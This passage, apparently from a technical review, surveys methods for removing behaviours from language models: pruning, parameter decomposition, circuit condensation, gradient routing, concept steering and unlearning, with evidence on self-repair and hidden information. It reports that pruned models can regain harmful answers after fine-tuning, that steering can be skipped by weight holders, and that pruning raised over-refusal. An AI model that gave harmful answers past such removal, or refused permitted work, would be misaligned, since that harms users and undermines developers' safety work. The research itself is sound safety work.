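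This would mislead someone who wanted to remove the behaviour, because the search identifies parts that could do the task on their own, not necessarily the parts that do it in the full model. If a practitioner deleted a circuit that relies on the second name, the model might still answer using the first.

Part of the problem may come from the rescaling of the residual stream before each component reads it. A pruned model has a weaker stream, so rescaling amplifies whatever is left, and a few units can have an effect that normally takes many. When Drori repeated the pruning with the scaling factors fixed at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in his wider model but worse in a narrower one.

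One important difference from the original work is that Drori set the removed units to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits, at about 100 units for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. A commenter on the post was surprised that zeroing gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite, but called the evidence that units change their roles "very crisp".

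There is also some evidence that the original circuits are real. The bracket circuit estimates nesting by averaging a signal over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues found these mistakes in the full, unpruned model, and even in dense models of similar ability. Because the explanation correctly predicted a new failure, it has probably captured something about the model. Drori criticises only the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. It is still uncertain whether sparse models have much smaller circuits once the search has to find faithful ones.

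### Splitting weights into simpler pieces

Another approach keeps the dense model and changes the units used to describe it. Researchers disagree about how necessary this is. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that ordinary MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Attention is harder to describe, since one function may involve several heads.

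The company Goodfire has developed a method called VPD, short for adversarial parameter decomposition, which splits both MLP and attention matrices into simpler pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each term, or subcomponent, reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. For an input $x$, it writes $(V_c \cdot x)\,U_c$, so if $V_c \cdot x$ is 3 and $U_c$ is (0.2, −0.1), it writes (0.6, −0.3). If the input has no component along $V_c$, the subcomponent writes nothing. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate features that share neurons.

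Many sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix, and most of them would be meaningless. VPD therefore searches for a set in which the model needs as few subcomponents as possible for each input. It trains a second network to estimate how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1, and then multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ anywhere between $g_c$ and 1. A subcomponent must stay if $g_c$ is 1, but if $g_c$ is 0, removing all or part of it should hardly change the model's predictions.

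There are far too many combinations of subcomponents to test them all, so VPD tests random ones and also uses adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser searches for the most damaging one. Suppose two subcomponents add +5 and −5 to the score of some token. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a search that removes all unneeded parts together could classify both as unneeded. Removing only the first lowers the score by 5. Adversarial ablation finds this case, so VPD counts both as important. This matters for editing because an editor usually removes one part and leaves others in place.

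Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million weights, about 28 million of which lie outside the token tables. They obtained around 10,000 active subcomponents, and an average token needed 205 of them. In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The researchers searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction with and without adversarial ablation, and got very different results.

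| Search | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her", others off | Probability of "her", worst combination of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversary | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| With adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The small set is easy to interpret. Four subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female, and two make a pronoun more likely after the verb "lost". By itself, the set predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does, but it omits everything that normally limits other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same flaw, because most searches switch off all the rejected parts at once. In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition proposed adversarial ablation as a remedy for Drori's problem too.

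VPD's own subcomponents pass this test only partly. The researchers searched for the combination that most changed the model's predictions and measured the change by KL divergence. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps, compared with 67 when they set all of the model's weight matrices to zero. Parts judged unimportant can therefore still matter a great deal in unusual combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, since an adversary can exploit random interference between unrelated parts, but they think a much better result is possible.

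Using only the important subcomponents also raises the model's loss on ordinary text from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model had reached a loss in that range after 8% to 12% of its training.

### Edits to the decomposed model

The clearest case of removal involves a closing bracket. After the text "<u,v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the two subcomponents, out of about 10,000, that contributed most to this prediction, and the probability fell to 0.046. The model now favoured other closing marks, such as a round bracket, so it still detected that something was open but no longer identified what. The deletion needed no training beyond the decomposition. The test covered only one prediction on one prompt, so it provides little evidence about side effects elsewhere.

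In their main editing experiment, they changed a behaviour instead of removing it. They found six subcomponents in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these subcomponents with the direction for the letter "o", scaled by a chosen factor. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit replaced one vector of 768 numbers in a matrix with about 2.4 million weights and required no gradient steps.

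The paper measures the edit's side effects by how much the model's predictions changed on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on unrelated text. It compares the edit with small adapters trained to do the same thing. An adapter trained on ten examples had a better trade-off than the edit near the emoticons but a worse one on unrelated text. An adapter trained on 947 examples had a better trade-off on both. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the edit's side effects as similarly low to those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges a gap in performance. The paper calls the example "cherry picked" because the model happened to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

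A later post from the company, *Exploration: fine-tuning with parameter decomposition*, describes an effort to make the same model unable to predict German. The first attempt rescaled 16 subcomponents linked to German, which also tended to ruin the model's French, Spanish and Italian. The experimenter had asked to preserve only English. Most of the 16 subcomponents had labels about foreign languages in general, and only one label mentioned German alone, so the second attempt rescaled only that subcomponent.

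With about four tokens of German to train on, this single change raised the model's loss on German to the level of random guessing and increased its loss on English by less than 0.1. Adapters with tens of thousands of adjustable numbers needed 32 tokens to do as well, and often ruined the model's performance in other languages. The single change barely affected French and Spanish but damaged Italian, apparently because the subcomponent labelled as German wasn't purely German.

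An optimiser chose the scaling factor, so this counts as retraining under the strict definition, even though it adjusted only one number. The best solution also reversed the subcomponent's sign instead of setting it to zero, which actively suppresses German and so isn't pruning. The comparison makes the method look better than it is, as the post acknowledges, because the decomposition had already used a lot of German text to find and label the subcomponent.

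Goodfire developed VPD and reported all of these results. The most compute-intensive part of editing with VPD is the decomposition, which involves training the subcomponents and the importance network, and repeatedly searching for damaging ablations. The same decomposition can then be used for many edits. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model only for a particular kind of text might take less compute. So far the method has worked on a model roughly a hundred times smaller than those Orgad and colleagues pruned to remove harmful responses, and on targets much simpler than harmful advice or flattery.

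### Training a behaviour into a smaller circuit

One can train a model until fewer connections are enough to produce a behaviour, instead of describing the behaviour in better units. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) does this by alternating between pruning and training. The method treats the model as a graph of attention heads and MLPs, with 2,041 connections in GPT-2 small and 43,993 in the largest model tested, Qwen3-4B.

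In each round, the method scores the remaining connections with EAP-IG, one of the gradient-based methods that Seth and colleagues compared, and cuts the weakest 30%. It then trains a small adapter so that the pruned model matches the original's full set of predicted probabilities, because an adapter trained only on right answers might learn a new way to reach them. The method keeps the result only if accuracy stays within five percentage points of its starting value and perplexity on unrelated text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, it restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

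Senthil Kumar tested eight models on four behaviours: the name task, subject-verb agreement, copying a repeated sequence and completing the documentation of Python functions. In 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, the final circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unchanged model at similar accuracy, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The reduction was largest for copying and the name task, at about 18-fold, and smallest for documentation, at 2.7-fold. In one of the two exceptions, documentation in Qwen3-0.6B, the method kept 1,877 connections, while EAP-IG needed 798.

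Senthil Kumar repeated the procedure with all weights frozen to test whether the careful search or the training had made the circuits smaller. With frozen weights, the circuits were larger in 29 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average. Most of the reduction in size therefore came from training, which suggests that better searching won't easily make up for leaving the weights unchanged.

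A computer can test every subset of a small circuit, which is impossible for a large one. A circuit with 13 connections, for example, has 8,192 subsets. Of 19 circuits small enough for this test, 11 had no unnecessary connections. For the name task, training produced a circuit with 24 heads, 17 of which had roles documented in earlier research. A frozen circuit of equal accuracy needed 61 heads, including 36 with no documented role.

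This work does not yet remove any behaviour. Cut connections still deliver activations from a nearly identical prompt, as in the edge-pruning experiments of Bhaskar and colleagues. The training also makes the small circuit sufficient for the behaviour without stopping other connections from carrying it, so deleting the circuit from the full model could leave a second route intact. Training meant to concentrate a behaviour for deletion should also penalise the model whenever it can still perform the behaviour with the circuit switched off.

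This method requires a new round of training for each behaviour, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail that determines the answer. Such pairs are easy to write for subject-verb agreement but much harder to write for flattery. However, the method works on existing models with up to four billion weights, far larger than any that weight-sparse training or VPD has been used on.

### Choosing the location before training

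With gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, a developer decides in advance where a behaviour will be stored. Normally, each training text can adjust every weight in the network. The developer instead labels some texts, such as passages about virology, and blocks part of their gradients so that those texts adjust only a reserved group of weights. After training, the developer deletes that group.

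Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and the developer adds 50 more. Passages labelled as virology adjust only the 50, while other text trains the network as usual. The model can use all 1,050 neurons while it learns, but whatever it learns from the virology passages should be stored in the extra 50. The developer can then prune those 50 without having to search for the right neurons, although the remaining network may need a little more training to adjust.

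An alternative, leaving the virology passages out of the training data, fails to the extent that the labels are incomplete, because the network still learns from every unlabelled passage. Routing may work better with incomplete labels. Once the reserved neurons handle virology, they also respond to unlabelled passages on the subject, so less of that knowledge has to develop elsewhere, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Selective gradient masking, a 2025 successor, also focused on mislabelled data and was tested by removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

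These experiments used language models with fewer than a billion weights. Developers must set up routing before training starts, so it can't help someone who already has a finished model, and it covers only behaviours that they thought to label. It also suits a subject such as virology better than a habit such as sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found an overlap between sycophancy and accepting valid corrections, so if a developer routed sycophantic conversations to reserved neurons, the ability to accept corrections might develop there too and be lost when those neurons were removed.

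### Turning concepts down at run time

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, the largest model in this group, which has about eight billion weights and is built to pass everything it generates through a layer of labelled concepts. An operator can suppress the concepts behind a harmful answer or overwrite them with the pattern for a refusal. The company reports that the two techniques together reduced the rate of harmful answers from 80% to 29% on a set of harmful prompts, without fine-tuning.

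The drawback is that the model must be trained with this unusual architecture from the start. The intervention is also a form of steering, applied while the model runs, so anyone with a copy of the weights can leave it out.

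## Whether the removed behaviour stays away and what else is damaged

When researchers switch off one part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss. Most researchers call this self-repair, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Self-repair can make an important part look unimportant before pruning, and it can restore some of the removed behaviour afterwards.

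### How later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of each layer in a model with seven billion weights. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's highest-scoring next token. Its total effect is the change in that score when the researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. On 1,209 prompts about facts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also removes information that later layers use.

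In these experiments, ablating a layer could lower the preferred token's score by less than the layer had contributed, for two reasons. Sometimes a later attention layer compensated for part of the loss. In one example, layer 20 contributed more after layer 18 was ablated. Late MLPs also normally push down the preferred token's score, and they pushed it down less when an earlier layer stopped raising it. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later neuron, reacting to that head, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

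Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta s - \Delta d,$$

where $\Delta s$ is the change in the correct token's score after ablation and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied enormously from one token to the next. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

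Self-repair happens partly because a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before making its prediction. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. Zero ablation changes the length more than other kinds of ablation do. In one case, zeroing a head raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token. Pruning a head has the same effect as zero-ablating it, so pruning will also produce this compensation.

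Another part comes from small groups of neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. These neurons differ between prompts, which makes them hard to delete along with the head. For one head Rushing and Nanda examined, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

They also suggest, more speculatively, that several heads can do the same job, and once one has done it, the others have nothing to add. This would fit the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. On a wider range of text, those heads sometimes copy names even without any ablation.

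Cancellation between layers is common in undamaged models too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, where 0 would mean they were unrelated. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the strength of the next layer's correction.

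Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. Researchers have studied circuits most closely in GPT-2, so experiments on it may be a poor guide to how pruning affects other models. In a model with strong corrections, deleting part of one layer should also remove some of the next layer's response to it. Deleting a part that does the correcting could let through something that the model normally suppresses. Patrawala and colleagues did not prune anything, so nobody has measured how much this matters for removing a behaviour.

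Importance scores are still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires deciding which parts belong in it, and that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest. An important head can lose much of its apparent effect and still stand out. Borderline parts are more of a problem, because uneven self-repair can move them to either side of the cut-off. Orgad and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues used gradient-based scores, which account for how later layers respond to a tiny change in a weight, but a backup head may respond only to a large cut. Rescoring the model after each round of pruning, as Pochinkov and Schoots did, can reveal parts that have become important since the previous round.

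### Whether a location tells you where to edit

Knowing where a model stores a fact may be of little help in changing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could already reproduce. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly, and then restores the original activations in a few layers. If the right answer returns, those layers probably carry the relevant information.

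They then edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. In layer 6, where their editing method is usually applied, edits worked slightly less well on facts for which tracing had pointed to that layer.

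Hase and colleagues tested four editing methods on erasing facts, where location might matter more than in replacing them, and on three other variants of the task. Causal tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked. They suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that the model has gathered in others. They conclude that where to intervene is a different question from the one causal tracing is used to answer, not that causal tracing is wrong.

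This result applies less directly to pruning. An edit can override a fact stored elsewhere by writing new information into the residual stream. Pruning adds no information, so cutting weights in layer 6 removes a fact only if the model depends on those weights to recall it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes a later result from controlled experiments, in which training randomly chosen regions of a model made it forget as well as training the regions that a localisation method had selected. That result also applies less directly to pruning, because unlearning usually means training a model to forget something.

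Some ways of finding a location do seem to help. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. When a prompt names an athlete, MLPs in certain layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and produce it in the form the prompt requires. They argue that methods which measure only the effect on the output, such as causal tracing, mostly find the extraction stage. Changing that stage leaves the fact in the residual stream, so a different kind of question may still bring it out.

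They tested this on three models with seven to nine billion weights, by fine-tuning them to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. One version changed only the lookup layers, and another changed the same number of weights in places selected by causal tracing. They then trained each edited model on the true sports of half of these athletes and asked about the other half. About 20% of the forgotten information came back after the edits to the lookup layers, compared with as much as 63% after the edits guided by causal tracing. After the causal-tracing edits, a simple classifier could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. The edits to the lookup layers also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions.

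In one experiment, they pruned the model by learning masks that set individual weights to zero and left the others unchanged. Among masks of equal size, those confined to the lookup layers again gave the most robust results. So targeting the lookup stage helps even when weights there can only be set to zero, rather than given new values.

The advantage was not universal. For example, when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player instead of scattered athletes, most choices of location worked about equally well. The 20% and 63% figures come from one task, because the facts in the other tasks were either too easy or too hard to relearn whatever the location. They also had to analyse each type of fact separately to find the lookup layers. There may be no comparable lookup stage for sycophancy, which involves a judgement about the user as well as knowledge of the answer.

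The damage from removing a behaviour depends on how much the model's abilities overlap, as well as where they are. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes experiments that varied only the model, keeping the data and unlearning algorithms the same. With all three algorithms, the target knowledge could be removed with less damage to other knowledge when the model's representations were less entangled. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) proposes treating evidence about location as one consideration in choosing which weights to change. That seems right for pruning too, since the weights most responsible for a behaviour may also be the ones other abilities depend on most.

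### Facts planted in known weights

One difficulty with all these comparisons is that nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and randomly assigned each group its own 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight.

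They then used three existing methods to remove the details of people in three of the groups and keep the rest. To check whether each method had changed the right weights, they measured the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct locations showed more sign of alteration than one from elsewhere. Chance would give a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. When the task was to make the smaller model forget email addresses, the best method scored 0.515. That method had barely targeted the right weights, yet the model's answers suggested that it had forgotten the addresses very well.

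For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple training method the true locations and let it change only those weights. It scored 0.915, which is unsurprising because it could change nothing else. Their durability test was more informative. It showed that knowing the true locations helped in some cases but made no visible difference in others. They trained every model further on details of other invented people, then counted how many of the forgotten people's addresses it revealed. The model from the method given the true locations revealed the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the best ordinary method did just as well, and in one setting the model from another ordinary method revealed nothing.

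Pruning might fail even if we knew exactly which weights held the personal details. The three groups to forget occupied 15% of the eligible weights, and those weights were already part of a working language model before the researchers added any personal details. Setting them all to zero would probably ruin the model. The training method avoided this by adjusting the weights instead of zeroing them.

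### Whether the information is gone or hidden

A model that stops giving an answer may still have the information in its weights. If fine-tuning brings the answer back, the information may have been there all along, or the fine-tuning may have taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that distinguishes the two. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of various events, then fine-tuned it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't help the model guess the year of another, so if it can now date events that were not in the fine-tuning data, that information must have remained in its weights.

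They report the result as a recovery rate,

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{unlearned}}}{a_{\text{original}}},$$

where each $a$ is a model's accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. The original model receives the same retraining, so the comparison allows for any general benefit of practice. If the unlearned model scores 66% and the original 75%, the recovery rate is 88%.

Deeb and Roger tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 with eight billion weights. One trains the model to assign low probability to the facts, another disrupts its activations on the subject, and the third trains it on wrong answers. They considered versions that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so the methods mostly hid the facts instead of removing them.

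A recovery rate well above zero does not always mean that knowledge has survived, because the test used multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing gets about 25% right, which would give a recovery rate of 33% in the example above. Subtracting the score from guessing lowers the 88% in that example to 82%, which does not change the conclusion.

An unlearning method can look more robust when tested on facts added by fine-tuning than it is on facts from the original training. Deeb and Roger found this when they fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then had it forget them. The results on planted facts in *LACUNA* may have the same weakness, although Boglioni and colleagues mixed their invented details with a large amount of ordinary training text, which is closer to how a model normally learns.

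This test is harder to run on a habit. Guo and colleagues ran into this when they changed the sport a model gave for all basketball players. A model that relearns the right answer for half of them can guess it for the other half, so its recovery is weak evidence of what it had kept. Similarly, a pruned model trained to flatter users about poetry may start to flatter them about business plans too, even if the pruning had completely removed the original habit. A fairer test would compare how quickly the pruned model and a similar model that had never been sycophantic learn the habit.

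### Pruning compared with fine-tuning

The methods that Deeb and Roger tested all change weights by training, and no method in *LACUNA* prunes them. The 88% figure is therefore evidence that fine-tuning often hides information, but it doesn't measure pruning. The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned showed a similar weakness, regaining much of their ability to give harmful answers. But the two results come from different tests on different behaviours, so they can't show whether fine-tuning or pruning removes behaviour for longer.

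The evidence on side effects is better, because Li and colleagues and Si and colleagues each tested both pruning and training on the same model. Fine-tuning removed more toxicity from GPT-2 small than pruning did, while pruning removed more unsafe answers from Mistral-7B than preference training did. In both cases, the approach that removed more of the unwanted behaviour also did more damage elsewhere, so a fair comparison would have to adjust the two approaches to remove the same amount.

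Pruning usually takes less computation because it can score all the weights in one pass over a few hundred examples. The advantage shrinks if the practitioner then has to create and test dozens of pruned models to choose how many weights to remove. Judging by the quick greedy search that Si and colleagues used, though, even this can take a modest amount of computation.

### What pruning does to a known circuit

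Researchers already understand how GPT-2 small uses a circuit of 26 attention heads to pick the right name in sentences about Mary and John, which makes this ability useful for studying the damage pruning does. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) used it in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*. They pruned the model as someone might to compress it, rather than to remove a behaviour. They chose heads or MLP neurons either at random or by the size of their weights, and did no training afterwards. The table shows how often each version preferred the right name to the wrong one, and its perplexity on simple stories.

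| Version | Right name preferred (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8 | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads removed, by size | 51.4 | 23.4 |
| 30% of heads removed, at random | 36.4 | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons removed, by size | 17.7 | 74.6 |
| 30% of neurons removed, at random | 35.6 | 102.1 |
| 70% of neurons removed, by size | 42.2 | 18,934 |

The model with 30% of its neurons removed by size consistently preferred the wrong name, whereas guessing would have been right 50% of the time. All 26 heads of the circuit were still there, so checking only that they existed would have found nothing wrong. But the heads that copy names now attended to the wrong one. One gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. The combined direct effect of these heads on the right answer changed from +3.58 to −1.10.

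The backup heads did not compensate for the damage. Their combined effect changed from +0.43 to −0.51, so they also pushed the output towards the wrong name. This suggests a limit to self-repair. A backup head can replace a missing head if the information both need is intact. Here, some of the neurons that helped provide that information were missing, and the backup heads produced the same error as the heads they would normally replace.

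It is less clear why the model came to prefer the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to the loss of the largest neurons, which they believe carry information about names and positions. But they describe removing the neurons with the smallest input weights. One of these statements must be wrong, so their explanation is doubtful, though their measurements of the heads may be sound. Oddly, removing 70% of the neurons also did less harm to the task than removing 30%. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that removing 70% left too little usable information to support either name, which moved the model back towards guessing.

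Whether pruning heads or neurons does more damage depends on the circuit. Faumi and Sumanathilaka repeated the experiment with the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years. That circuit relies more on MLPs. Removing 30% of the neurons by size reduced accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of the heads by size reduced it to 66.1%.

These cuts were far larger than those in most attempts to remove a behaviour. Thirty per cent of GPT-2 small's neurons is about 11,000, whereas Martra and colleagues removed at most 40 neurons from a larger model. The experiment also used only one small model, with no safety training, and a single random seed. It shows that a reversal is possible, but not that careful pruning causes one. Reversing refusal would be serious because the model could then favour harmful requests over harmless ones.

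### Why average scores miss rare abilities

In the table above, perplexity is a poor measure of the damage. The pruned version with the lowest perplexity had lost nearly all of its ability to choose the right name. The version that most often chose the wrong name had a lower perplexity than both randomly pruned versions. Perplexity averages over all the words in a text, and few of them depend on this circuit.

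Pruning can remove a rarely used ability while barely changing average loss or benchmark scores. If one token in 1,000 depends on the ability, and removing it makes each of those tokens 100 times less likely, the average loss rises by only 0.0046 and perplexity by less than 0.5%. If 20 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions test the ability, removing it completely lowers the score by at most 0.2 percentage points. A different selection of 10,000 questions could easily change the score by more than that.

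Targeted pruning is also likely to concentrate its damage in a few subjects, because the method protects whatever the preservation set covers. If that set and the benchmark both consist of general questions, the benchmark will mostly test what the method has protected. Orgad and colleagues had to write their own questions to find the rise in over-refusal. Useful tests cover subjects close to the removed behaviour, or abilities that probably share weights with it, such as accepting a valid correction in a model pruned to remove sycophancy.

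Rare failures also make it hard to show that a behaviour has gone. If a pruned model gives no harmful answers to 300 randomly chosen requests, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that received a million such requests would give about 10,000 harmful answers. The 1% limit also assumes that future requests will resemble the ones in the test, and someone trying to bring the behaviour back would look for requests that don't.
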